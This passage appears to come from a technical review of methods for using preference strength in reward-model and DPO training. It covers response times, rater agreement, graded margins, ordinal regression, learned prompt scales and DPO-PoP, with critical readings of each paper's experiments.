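Suppose the true reward difference is 1, and both $t$ and $\tilde r$ are 10 per cent too high. The obvious loss gives an estimate of 0.91, which is 9 per cent off. The corrected loss gives 1.009, because the two errors affect the estimate only through their product.

The experiments by Sawarni and colleagues support the mathematics, but they don't test whether people make choices the way the loss assumes. The most realistic experiment used about 500,000 images generated from text prompts, with an existing model's scores as the true rewards. The corrected loss recovered these rewards more accurately than training on choices alone, but Sawarni and colleagues simulated the choices and response times with the same drift-diffusion model that the loss assumes.

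### When raters differ

Response time could also show how strongly different people feel. Suppose 75 per cent of raters prefer response A by 0.5, and the other 25 per cent prefer response B by 2.5. With a barrier of 1, A gets 55 per cent of the votes, although the average preference favours B by 0.25. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these votes would give A the higher reward.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how to recover the average preference in such cases. They average the raters' choices, giving more weight to quicker ones. If the height of the barrier is known, the result is correct on average however preferences vary between raters. If the height is unknown, they estimate it from the distribution of response times. The method works even when each anonymous rater makes only one choice. *In-Context Reward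 Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a related problem, in which models must infer a new person's rewards from examples in their input. Binary labels alone are not always enough for this, and the paper shows that adding response times solves the problem.

The weak point in Echenique and colleagues' main results is the assumption that all raters have the same barrier. At a reward difference of 1, a rater with a barrier of 2 takes 1.93 units of time on average, compared with 0.76 for a rater with a barrier of 1. If we assumed that both had a barrier of 1, the more cautious rater would seem slower than someone with no preference. Echenique and colleagues suggest adjustments for raters whose barriers differ. They also tested their method on real choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, and it did better than using choices alone. Such choices involve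 very little reading, unlike choices between chatbot responses.

ResponseRank needs weaker assumptions. It requires only that quicker choices within a group indicate stronger preferences, whatever the exact relationship between time and strength. However, rankings within each rater's work cannot show that one rater cares more than another.

### Measuring whether a model has learned strength

A reward model can pick the preferred response in every pair and still get the strength of every preference wrong. Calibration error, which compares a model's predicted probabilities with the true ones, rises with both kinds of mistake, so it can't distinguish between picking the wrong response and getting the strength wrong. It also changes if we double all the rewards.

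Kaufmann and colleagues therefore introduce the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). It is the ordinary correlation, over many pairs of items, between the true and predicted sizes of the gap, ignoring which item is better:

$$\text{PDC} = \operatorname{Corr}\big(|r(y) - r(y')|,\; |\hat r(y) - \hat r(y')|\big)$$

Suppose three pairs have true reward differences of 1, 2 and 3. A model that predicts 2, 4 and 6 has a PDC of 1, because only relative sizes matter. A model that predicts 2, 2.5 and 2 gets every preference right but has a PDC of 0. A model that predicts −2, −4 and −6 gets every preference wrong and still has a PDC of 1, so PDC is useful only alongside accuracy.

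For language models, it makes sense to compute PDC only over pairs of responses to the same prompt, because the zero point of each prompt's rewards is arbitrary.

The larger problem is that PDC requires the true rewards, which are known only in simulations. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on a large dataset and treating its rewards as the true ones when evaluating models trained on small parts of the same data. This is a weak substitute because Bradley-Terry training treats wide agreement on a preference as a sign that the preference is strong. If nearly everyone prefers the text without a spelling mistake, the Bradley-Terry model will learn a large reward difference, and a model that correctly learned a small one will score lower.

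### ResponseRank in simulation

In their simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues generated items with 20 random attributes and used a random neural network to assign the true rewards. Each training set had just 50 preferences in five groups, and they multiplied each group's response times by its own random factor to imitate fast and slow raters. They ran every condition 100 times with fresh data.

In these runs, ResponseRank needed about 31 to 42 preferences instead of Bradley-Terry's 50, which is the 61 to 83 per cent mentioned earlier. The saving was largest when the choices and times within each group contained no noise, and smallest when they came from a drift-diffusion model. The table gives the results with all 50 preferences.

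| Method | Accuracy, no noise | PDC, no noise | Accuracy, drift-diffusion | PDC, drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.7% | 0.53 | 76.3% | 0.50 |
| ResponseRank | 82.1% | 0.67 | 77.7% | 0.56 |
| ResponseRank without grouping by rater | 73.3% | 0.42 | 69.9% | 0.33 |
| ResponseRank with shuffled times | 69.0% | 0.27 | 67.2% | 0.23 |

The last row is a control, in which shuffling the response times between preferences keeps the method the same but removes the information about strength. The drop in accuracy and PDC confirms that ResponseRank's advantage came from the response times. With shuffled times, ResponseRank was about 9 points less accurate than Bradley-Terry, so ranking by a useless signal is considerably worse than not ranking at all. Kaufmann and colleagues see the result as a sign of robustness because accuracy stayed above chance, but Bradley-Terry is the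 more relevant comparison for a developer, who could use it instead.

Grouping matters almost as much. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the version without grouping as slightly above the baseline, but in their tables it performs worse than Bradley-Terry in every setting where raters' speeds varied. When all simulated raters worked at the same speed, grouping made little difference in most settings.

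Reward differences can also be predicted from the response times themselves, using a formula that links the two. When raters had the same speed and the formula was exactly right, this was slightly more accurate than ResponseRank (83.2 against 81.5 per cent without noise). When speeds varied, accuracy fell to 64.2 per cent. With real raters, a developer would not know the formula and could not expect equal speeds, so using only the order of the response times is safer.

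### Agreement, stated strength and response time on real data

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three real signals on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses from 227 crowdworkers. Each pair has four annotations, each recording the preferred response, whether the preference is clear or slight, and the time spent. To imitate ordinary data collection, they took the direction of each preference from one randomly chosen annotation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a reward model 30 times per condition and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark whose prompts and responses differ from MultiPref's.

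| Strength signal | RewardBench 2 score | Change from Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 | |
| Agreement between the four raters | 55.6 | +3.0 |
| Stated strength, clear or slight | 53.2 | +0.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 | −4.9 |
| Response time | 47.2 | −5.4 |

Agreement was the only signal that clearly helped. The agreement score counts each clear preference as 1 and each slight preference as 0.5, subtracts the votes for the other response and divides by four. For example, two clear votes and one slight vote for a response, with one slight vote against it, give (2 + 0.5 − 0.5)/4 = 0.5. With agreement as the signal, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's final score using about 30 per cent fewer pairs. But each pair needed four annotations instead of one, so ResponseRank needed about 2.8 times as many annotations in total.

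More votes would help any method, so the gain may not come from the ranking itself. Kaufmann and colleagues also gave the agreement scores to Bradley-Terry, as target probabilities in place of the usual 0 or 1. This gained only 0.5 points (p = 0.314). Using the average opinion of all four raters as the target, which is close to training on all four votes, lost 0.4 points (p = 0.694). Ranking therefore seems to be a better use of the extra votes, at least on this benchmark. This result calls for some caution because the researchers tuned the training settings by hand on RewardBench 2, although they used the same settings for every method.

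The gain also does not show that agreement measures strength, since obvious but trivial preferences still rank near the top. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model gives the better response a higher reward, and confident preferences could help with that even if they are ranked incorrectly by strength. Some of the improvement was in the benchmark's ties category, which Kaufmann and colleagues interpret as better calibration.

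The improvement from using stated strength was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.414). This is partly because the signal has only two levels, so each ranking could hold at most one clear and one slight preference from the same rater. Slight preferences outnumbered clear ones, and a third of all preferences were left unpaired and received ordinary Bradley-Terry training. The test therefore provides little evidence about strength labels with more levels or about direct comparisons of strength.

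Ranking preferences by response time worked no better than ranking them at random. Within one rater's work, the correlation between response time and agreement was only −0.08. A strong negative correlation would have meant that raters chose faster when they agreed with the consensus. Response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length, so it mostly reflected reading. Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05. The recorded times also included the minutes raters spent answering further questions and justifying their choices. Recording the time of the first click might give a better signal, but nobody has shown this for chatbot responses.

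Random rankings contain no information about strength, so they serve as a control for the effect of the loss itself. On held-out pairs from MultiPref, the model trained on them was more accurate than the Bradley-Terry model (72.2 against 70.9 per cent). This is probably because three passes through the data were too many for Bradley-Terry, which reached 74.2 per cent after two, and the ranking loss reduced overfitting. Response time, with an accuracy of 72.4 per cent, would have looked helpful if the only test had been against the three-pass Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref.

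### Choosing the size of the groups

Longer rankings contain more information when the signal is good. When Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement as the signal, RewardBench 2 scores rose as the maximum length increased from two preferences to five. Longer rankings are also more sensitive to errors. When the researchers shuffled the agreement scores of half the preferences, the full-length rankings did worse than Bradley-Terry, while rankings of two were affected much less.

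A developer with an untested signal should therefore start with groups of two and include a control with shuffled strengths. If the real signal does not clearly beat the shuffled one on data unlike the training set, a longer ranking will probably make the results worse.

Better reward models do not always produce better policies, and there is little evidence on that point. Kaufmann and colleagues trained simulated robots and a simulated car with reward models fitted to 4,000 artificial preferences, using the exact difference in reward as the strength signal. Averaged over five runs, ResponseRank led to a higher final reward in three of four environments, but most differences were within the margin of error. They did not train a language model with any of their reward models.

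## Turning graded strength labels into margins

ResponseRank uses categories such as "slightly better" only to rank preferences by strength. The more common approach assigns each category its own margin, so the developer has to decide how large a reward difference each category stands for.

### Fixed margins

Meta took this approach in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of openly released language models. Raters picked the better of two responses and marked it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta tried two sets of margins in its reward model's loss. The table's last column shows how often Meta's finished reward model for helpfulness agreed with raters on held-out pairs.

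| Category | Smaller margin | Larger margin | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.7% |

Meta found that margins could make the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses clearly differed. Its researchers consider accuracy on those pairs most important for the final chatbot.

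According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished after scaling, and using strength labels has not become standard practice. The improvements may have diminished because a larger reward model with more data recovers more of the preference strength from binary labels alone.

### Multiplying the loss instead

Wang and colleagues asked their raters for three grades and coded "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as $m = 1$, 2 and 3. They then compared Meta's method, which subtracts $m$ from the reward difference $\Delta r$, with a loss of their own that they call Scaled Bradley-Terry:

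$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta r)$$

Multiplying the loss by 3 has the same effect as putting three copies of the preference in the dataset. The table shows the gradient for one "much better" preference at three stages of training.

| Current reward difference | No strength label | Margin of 3 | Loss multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.881 | −0.993 | −2.642 |
| 1 | −0.269 | −0.881 | −0.807 |
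| 4 | −0.018 | −0.269 | −0.054 |

At a reward difference of 1, adding a margin and scaling the loss have nearly the same effect. When the model favours the rejected response by 2, the margin adds little to the gradient, because the gradient of the margin loss can never exceed 1 in size. Scaling triples the gradient, so a "much better" label given to the wrong response does more damage under scaling. At a difference of 4, scaling has almost no effect, but the margin still widens the gap.

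The methods also lead to different final rewards. Suppose four raters judge the same pair, three prefer A, and all four use the same grade. Scaling multiplies all four losses by the same number, which does not move the minimum, so the loss is lowest at a reward difference of $\log 3$, about 1.1, whether the grade is "slightly better" or "much better". With margins, the minimum is at about 1.8 for "slightly better" and 3.7 for "much better". Scaling changes how much a preference counts in training, and affects the size of its reward difference only indirectly.

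Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. When training started from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7, in the same order. The scaled loss scored highest both times, but the differences are small and have no error bars. RewardBench checks only which response gets the higher reward, so predicting the size of the difference accurately doesn't raise a method's score.

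The raw grades were noisy, with a weighted kappa between raters of only 0.489. Three to five people judged most pairs, and Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar grades for each. They dropped the 10 per cent of pairs on which those three were more than two points apart, and then the 22 per cent whose average rounded to zero. Agreement rose to 0.878, but removing dissenting grades is bound to raise it. Because nearly every pair had at least three annotations and some pairs were discarded, each surviving label required about four annotations or more. A developer who buys a single grade per preference should expect it to be only as reliable as the raw labels.

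The grades, averaged over raters, had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings. This is weaker support than it looks, because the same people gave both the ratings and the grades in one sitting.

### Learning the category boundaries

Developers have to make up the number, whether they subtract it or multiply by it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that these values are not based on a model of how people choose a category, and that developers must retune them whenever the categories change. It makes the same criticism of a method from Apple that replaces the grades with target probabilities, such as 95 per cent for the strongest category and 65 per cent for the weakest.

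Meta's results suggest that equal spacing is wrong. Converting the agreement rates in the first table with the Bradley-Terry formula gives reward differences of 1.43, 0.73, 0.44 and 0.19. The step from "better" to "significantly better" is more than twice as large as either of the other steps, although Meta's margins make all three equal. The conversion is rough because the rates depend on the quality of the reward model as well as on the raters.

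The paper's remedy is ordinal regression. It assumes that a rater perceives the reward difference $s$ between two responses with some logistic noise, and reports the category into which the perceived difference falls. The boundaries between categories, $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \dots < \zeta_K$, are parameters that training adjusts along with the reward model. In the symmetric version, the same boundaries with a minus sign apply when the rater prefers the other response. The probability of grade $k$ is then

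$$P(k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_k - s) \quad (k = 1, \dots, K), \qquad P(0) = \sigma(\zeta_1 - s) - \sigma(-\zeta_1 - s)$$

where $\zeta_{K+1}$ is infinite and grade 0 means that the responses are about equal. The loss is $-\log P$ of the grade that the rater gave.

Suppose the boundaries are 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5, and the reward difference is 1. The model assigns 20 per cent probability to "about equal", 24 per cent to "slightly better", 30 per cent to "better" and 8 per cent to "much better". The remaining 18 per cent goes to grades that favour the other response.

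For the top grade, the formula simplifies to $\sigma(s - \zeta_K)$, so the loss is exactly Meta's margin loss with a learned margin. For the lower grades, the loss also penalizes reward differences that are too large. The loss for "slightly better" is lowest at a reward difference of 1.0, halfway between the grade's boundaries. If the model's reward difference is 3, the gradient is +0.74, so training reduces the difference. With a fixed margin of 1, the gradient would be −0.12, and training would keep increasing it.

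Learning the boundaries still leaves at least one number to set by hand. The paper proves that if a model places every training example in the right category, multiplying all rewards and boundaries by the same factor above 1 always lowers the loss further. In practice the boundaries kept growing during training, so the researchers added a penalty on their size and tuned its weight by hand. This weight influences the overall scale of the rewards. An error in scale is less serious than an error in the spacing of the boundaries, because a developer can correct the scale by adjusting $\beta$ when training the policy.

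The researchers compared the methods on three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks, for twelve comparisons in all. The symmetric version had the best average score in seven. It beat fixed margins in nine and tied in one, and it beat the scaled loss in nine, with an average lead of about 2 points over each. But each result came from a single training run, and another experiment in the paper suggests that scores vary by more than 2 points between runs. In that experiment, moving every training label up or down one grade at random gave a RewardBench score of 84.6, compared with 84.3 for clean labels, while moving only three-quarters of the labels gave 80.8.

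The paper interprets the stable scores as evidence of robustness to miscalibrated raters. The scores could also be stable because the benchmark tests only the direction of a preference, which a shift of one grade never reverses.

Predicting the grades themselves is a better test of whether the model has learned how strong preferences are. On validation data from HelpSteer3, a dataset with seven grades from "much worse" to "much better", the model predicted about 55 per cent of grades exactly and about 85 per cent to within one level. On 448 test examples from the older HelpSteer2, the figures were 29.7 and 72.5 per cent.

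A model can often get within one level without learning anything. In the HelpSteer2 data that Wang and colleagues describe, about 22 per cent of pairs are graded zero and 33 per cent show a slight preference in either direction. Always guessing "about equal" would therefore be within one level about 55 per cent of the time. The learned model is within one level 17 points more often than that constant guess, but exactly right only about 8 points more often.

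The researchers also fitted boundaries to reward models already trained with margins or scaling. None of these models came within one level of the label more than 48.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than the constant guess. But they fitted the boundaries on the training data, where reward differences are probably inflated, so the result is weak evidence of how well margins would work with properly fitted boundaries.

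When the model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the average size of its mistake was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Part of this drop probably comes from the penalty, which keeps all rewards small. Dividing each mistake by the same model's typical reward difference would give a fairer comparison.

### A learned scale for each prompt

Ordinal regression uses the same boundaries for every prompt. In September 2026, Khorasani and colleagues proposed keeping Meta's fixed margins but adding a scale $q(x)$ that varies from prompt to prompt, because raters find some prompts harder to judge than others. They work with DPO, so $\Delta r$ is now the difference between implicit rewards. The margin is $\tau m$, where $m$ is the grade from 1 to 3 and $\tau$ is a constant. They test two formulas for the input to the logistic function:

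$$\text{advantage-only:}\quad \frac{\Delta r}{q(x)} - \tau m \qquad\qquad \text{whole-residual:}\quad \frac{\Delta r - \tau m}{q(x)}$$

For a "better" preference with $m = 2$ and $\tau = 1$, the advantage-only formula means the reward difference must exceed 4 to pass the margin if $q$ is 2, but only 1 if $q$ is 0.5. With the whole-residual formula, it must exceed 2 in both cases, and $q$ changes only how steep the loss is. The gradient at the margin is −0.25 if $q$ is 2 and −1 if $q$ is 0.5.

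The right formula depends on what raters mean by their grades. A rater who says "much better" because the difference is obvious, as with a single spelling mistake, is measuring it against the noise, which fits the advantage-only formula. If the rater means that the difference is important, the grade measures it in units of reward, which fits the whole-residual formula. Khorasani and colleagues checked whether grades in HelpSteer3 predict another rater's vote, and their result fits either meaning. When the other raters agreed on the better response, the held-out rater sided with them 96.4 per cent of the time if their average grade was low and 100 per cent if it was high.

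The harder problem is to find $q$. Khorasani and colleagues prove when the margins are enough to determine it for a single prompt, assuming that the values of the whole-residual formula are known for every comparison. They are enough unless one can assign a number $h(y)$ to each response such that

$$\tau m = h(y^+) - h(y^-)$$

for every comparison. Suppose the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 reproduce all three, so $q$ could be anything. If the last margin is 3 instead, no set of numbers works. Adding the formula's values for the first two comparisons and subtracting the third then cancels the rewards and leaves $1/q$.

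If grades measured strength perfectly, the margins would be additive and $q$ would be undetermined. $q$ can be determined from the comparisons only where the numbers attached to the categories are inconsistent with a single scale. No training prompt in HelpSteer2 meets this condition, and only 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3 do, largely because most prompts have just one pair of responses.

Khorasani and colleagues therefore estimate $q$ from the content of the prompt. They split the prompts into five parts and train five pilot policies, each on four of the parts, with category margins and no scale. Each pilot then computes implicit reward differences for the part left out of its training. A small network learns to predict $q$ from the prompt, within a range of 0.5 to 2, and stays fixed while the final policy trains. The fit tends to raise $q$ for prompts on which the pilots fall short of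 the margins. They acknowledge that this may reflect noisy raters, but also difficult tasks or errors in the pilots.

They also test a version that divides each response's log ratio by its number of tokens. Without this division, the same margin can require very different changes per token for short and long responses. At their setting of $\beta = 0.05$, a margin of 3 corresponds to a change of 60 in the log odds between two responses, which is far more per token for a 50-token response than for a 500-token one.

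The table shows how often policies trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct beat ordinary DPO on HelpSteer3 prompts. The judge was a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Win rate, 400 prompts | Win rate, 800 other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Category margins alone | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| With learned scale, advantage-only | 54.5% | 53.3% |
| With learned scale, whole-residual | 59.4% | 55.8% |
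| With length normalisation, no learned scale | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| With length normalisation and whole-residual scale | 68.0% | 65.3% |

On the 800 prompts, neither the learned scale nor length normalisation added more than 2 points alone, but together they added more than 10. The full method beat the version without a learned scale in 57.7 per cent of direct comparisons on those prompts (95 per cent confidence interval 54.3 to 61.0). On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, GPT-4.1 compared each policy's responses with GPT-4-Turbo's. The length-corrected win rate was 21.6 per cent for the full method and 16.4 per cent for DPO.

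The intervals account for variation from the choice of prompts but not between training runs, and the main results come from a single random seed. The comparison also leaves out the computation used for the pilots. For the 8B model, the five pilots took a total of 1,133 updates, while the final policy and the DPO model took 150 each. How well DPO would do with a similar amount of computation spent on tuning it is still unknown.

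Category margins alone had a modest effect on the 8B model and almost none on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where the version trained with them won 50.6 per cent of the time on the 800 prompts.

### When a category is the better buy

A developer with no strength labels can take margins from a model. ODPO (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024), a variant of DPO, can set the margin from the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) uses the average reward difference across an ensemble of reward models. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts the margin according to the reward model's confidence, to avoid the expense of human annotation. But if the reward models were trained on binary labels, these margins contain no new information from raters, and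 wide agreement among raters can again be mistaken for strong preference.

None of these studies collected strength comparisons, so the choice between the two kinds of human label depends on their properties. A category requires less reading and describes a single preference. The developer can average it over several raters, and it stays valid when someone deletes another preference or adds a new batch of data. A strength comparison involves two preferences and is lost if either turns out to be unusable.

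Ordinal regression could also weaken one of the main arguments for comparisons, which is that raters draw the line between "slightly" and "much" in different places. With a few hundred grades from each rater, a developer could learn separate boundaries for each rater and one reward model for all of them. This would correct for strict and generous raters, but not for a rater whose standards change during the work.

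Strength comparisons remain useful when most preferences share a grade, which is likely when both responses come from the same strong model. If raters call 90 per cent of preferences "slightly better" and the rest "better", the grades order only 18 per cent of all pairs of preferences, and every "slightly better" preference gets the same margin. The developer can then keep the grades and collect strength comparisons only among the "slightly better" preferences.

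## Judging whether the strength labels helped

A developer who has paid for strength labels needs to know whether they improved the trained model, and whether something cheaper would have done the same. Chittepu and colleagues appear to have published the only test of strength comparisons on language models. Their method, DPO-PoP, beat plain DPO on most measures. But it also trained for longer, used some preferences more often than others, and pushed responses apart more strongly, so the labels may account for only part of the improvement.

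### Results with labels derived from scores

In DPO-PoP, the model's current reward difference for the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one. Chittepu and colleagues keep the margin between 0 and 10, so a negative reward difference gives a margin of zero. In their main experiments they trained Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, and used the dataset's scores to decide which preference in each pair was stronger. They compared DPO-PoP, with iterative and with random sampling, against four baselines:

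- plain DPO
- DPO with a fixed margin of 1
- DPO with the difference between the two responses' scores as the margin
- DPO with the loss multiplied by that score difference, as in Scaled Bradley-Terry.

The table gives the results for the 3B model, averaged over six runs. Accuracy is the share of held-out UltraFeedback pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher implicit reward. The rank correlation measures how closely the order of the model's reward differences matches the order of the score differences. The win rate compares each model's responses with those of plain DPO, as judged by the reward model UltraRM. The AlpacaEval figure is the length-corrected win rate against a fixed opponent.

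| Method | Accuracy | Rank correlation | RewardBench | Win rate over plain DPO | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.300 | 75.5 | | 11.7% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 0.298 | 75.8 | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Score margins | 71.9% | 0.345 | 77.5 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Loss scaled by scores | 72.1% | 0.345 | 77.1 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0% | 0.366 | 76.7 | 57.8% | 12.3% |
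| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 0.369 | 78.9 | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The model trained with iterative sampling was best at classifying UltraFeedback pairs, but the one trained with random sampling generated the best responses. Random sampling's win rate is only 1.1 points higher than that of score margins. If the paper's error figures are standard deviations, a gap of that size would arise by chance about 11 per cent of the time. On AlpacaEval the gap is 1.8 points, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

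It is surprising that DPO-PoP beats score margins, because its comparisons came from the same scores and contain less information. They record which score difference is larger but not by how much. Any advantage must therefore come from how DPO-PoP uses the information. Its margins may work better because they grow with the model's own rewards, while a margin in UltraFeedback points may be the wrong size for those rewards. Longer training or the choice of pairs could also explain the advantage.

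The rank correlations suggest that DPO-PoP learned something about strength. But the scaled loss, which has no margin and only gives strong preferences more weight, raised the correlation by about two-thirds as much as DPO-PoP did. Random sampling also gives strong preferences more weight, and Chittepu and colleagues describe it as a bootstrapped relative of the scaled loss.

Under iterative sampling, the model ordered strengths well but got their relative sizes wrong. Its Pearson correlation with the score differences was 0.245, compared with 0.294 for plain DPO and 0.364 for random sampling. On RewardBench, iterative sampling gained 12 points over plain DPO on ordinary chat and 10 on safety, but lost 5 on the harder chat pairs and 6 on reasoning. Random sampling gained 7 points over plain DPO on ordinary chat and 10 on safety, lost 2 on the harder chat pairs and stayed about level on reasoning.

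The 8B model gave a similar picture.

| Method | Accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate over plain DPO | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 69% | 71.6 | | 10.4% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 69% | 71.4 | 55% | 11.1% |
| Score margins | 70% | 73.7 | 59% | 11.2% |
| Loss scaled by scores | 71% | 73.0 | 52% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 82% | 75.4 | 56% | 12.9% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71% | 76.3 | 63% | 14.6% |

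These figures have no error bars, but the methods rank in the same order by win rate as they did with the 3B model. The result therefore does not depend on one model, although both models come from the same family and were trained on the same dataset.

### Results with labels from GPT-4.1-mini

A developer would normally get strength comparisons from raters, because they are unnecessary when a dataset already has scores. In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained the 3B model on GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons of randomly paired preferences from a set of 5,000.

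In the newest version of the paper, from July 2026, DPO-PoP won 62.2 per cent of its comparisons with plain DPO, and score margins won 56.9 per cent of theirs. The figures in an earlier version were 65 and 58 per cent, so the lead over score margins has shrunk from 7 percentage points to about 5. The newer figures are probably more reliable, because the revision reports averages over six runs for its main experiments and the earlier figures had no error bars.

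In the earlier version, the other measures show little or no improvement in classification. DPO-PoP and plain DPO both had a test accuracy of 63 per cent, and on RewardBench DPO-PoP scored 73.5 and plain DPO 73.9. The rank correlation with the score differences was 0.143 for plain DPO, 0.165 for DPO-PoP and 0.171 for the scaled loss. On AlpacaEval, DPO-PoP had a length-corrected win rate of 12.4 per cent, which is well above plain DPO's 8.9 but close to the 11.8 for score margins, a difference of about five of the benchmark's 805 instructions.

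### Classifying preferences and writing good responses

Chittepu and colleagues see a trade-off in these results and attribute it to iterative sampling's extra training on weak preferences. They recommend iterative sampling for a model that will judge responses in one fixed domain and random sampling for a model that will write responses.

Iterative sampling improved both accuracy and win rate over plain DPO, so the trade-off exists only between iterative and random sampling. We still need to explain why random sampling achieved a higher win rate with no gain in accuracy than iterative sampling did with a gain of 9 points.

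Accuracy counts every pair equally, however strong the preference. Suppose a test set contains nine weak preferences with a strength of 0.2 each and one strong preference with a strength of 3. One model ranks all nine weak pairs correctly and the strong pair wrongly, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. Another ranks the strong pair correctly but only five of the weak ones, so its accuracy is 60 per cent. If we let each model choose a response from every pair, the first loses 3 units of reward through its one mistake, and the second loses 0.8 through its four.

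Chittepu and colleagues plotted accuracy against the score difference and found that iterative sampling was more accurate on pairs with small score differences, but its accuracy dropped on pairs with large ones. Overall accuracy therefore overstates how useful the model's judgement is.

Accuracy may depend little on preference strength. In an experiment with synthetic data, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, replaced the true rewards of a set of responses with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which removed the information about which gaps were large. Models trained on preferences generated from the new rewards ranked the responses more accurately than models trained on preferences from the true rewards, especially when data were scarce, because the smallest gaps had become wider. A developer who looked only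 at accuracy would have concluded that discarding strength was an improvement.

Other papers on DPO margins disagree about how to treat weak preferences. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) attributes its gains on a summarisation task to giving more weight to pairs that a reward model barely separates. In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei argue that the success of methods such as DPO depends critically on how accurately the model ranks responses. In the iterative sampling results, the most accurate model did not produce the best responses, which counts against a simple version of that claim.

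The disagreement may depend on whether the weak preferences are correct. More training on a pair with a small gap can teach the model a real but subtle difference, unless the gap is only noise in the score, in which case the model learns the noise. A developer can check by having several people judge a few hundred of the weakest preferences again. If they agree with the recorded direction only slightly more than half the time, the developer has little reason to emphasise those pairs in this dataset.

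### What the generalisation bound can explain

Chittepu and colleagues support their account of the trade-off with a bound on the error rate of a linear reward model. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples:

$$P(\text{wrong order}) \le \frac{\hat L}{\log 2} + 2\Lambda R\,\frac{\big(\sum_i m_i^{-2}\big)^{1/2}}{n} + \Big(\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\Big)^{1/2}$$

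Here $\hat L$ is the average training loss with margins. The middle term, discussed earlier, favours random sampling because small margins increase it.

The proof starts from a count of errors, which is 1 when the model ranks a pair wrongly and 0 otherwise. It replaces this count with a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 as the reward difference rises from 0 to the margin $m_i$. The ramp's steepness is $1/m_i$, so when the margin is small, a slight change to the model can change the measured error a lot, and the model can fit noise more easily. The $1/m_i^2$ comes from this effect. The last step uses the fact that the ramp is never higher than the logistic loss divided by $\log 2$.

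The theorem requires every margin to be positive, but DPO-PoP breaks this requirement from its first update. The policy is then identical to the reference policy, so all implicit rewards and margins are zero. Later in training, the margin is zero again whenever the model ranks the weaker preference wrongly. A single zero margin makes the sum infinite, so the bound is infinite for both kinds of sampling and cannot show which is better.

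Raising the zeros to a small positive number would not help much. If $\Lambda R$ is 10 and all 120,000 margins equal 1, the middle term is about 0.06. Lowering just one margin to 0.001 raises the term to about 0.18. The result would therefore depend largely on which minimum margin was chosen.

The first term is also a problem because it equals 1 when a reward difference exactly equals its margin and the loss is $\log 2$, so the bound allows an error rate of 100 per cent. To guarantee an error rate below 29 per cent, which plain DPO achieved on the test set, the average loss would have to be below 0.20. Even if the other two terms were zero, this would require the stronger preference's reward difference to exceed its margin by at least 1.5 on average.

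The theorem also treats each margin as part of the data, with each example and its margin drawn independently of the others. But in DPO-PoP the margins come from the model being trained and change with it, and one preference can appear in several comparisons. The bound may still reflect a real tendency for a model to fit noise when it has to respect many tiny gaps, but it does not establish that this tendency caused the results.

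Pukdee and colleagues give a bound that copes better with tiny gaps. It concerns ordinary Bradley-Terry training and puts a lower limit on accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} \ge \max_{k>0}\left[P(|\Delta r| \ge k) - \frac{C}{k^2 \lambda}\right]$$

The first term is the share of test pairs whose true reward difference is at least $k$. In the second term, $C$ depends on the model's complexity and the amount of data. $\lambda$, called connectivity, measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test set. If a fifth of the test pairs have differences smaller than the chosen $k$, those pairs lower the limit by at most 20 points, even if some of their differences are zero.

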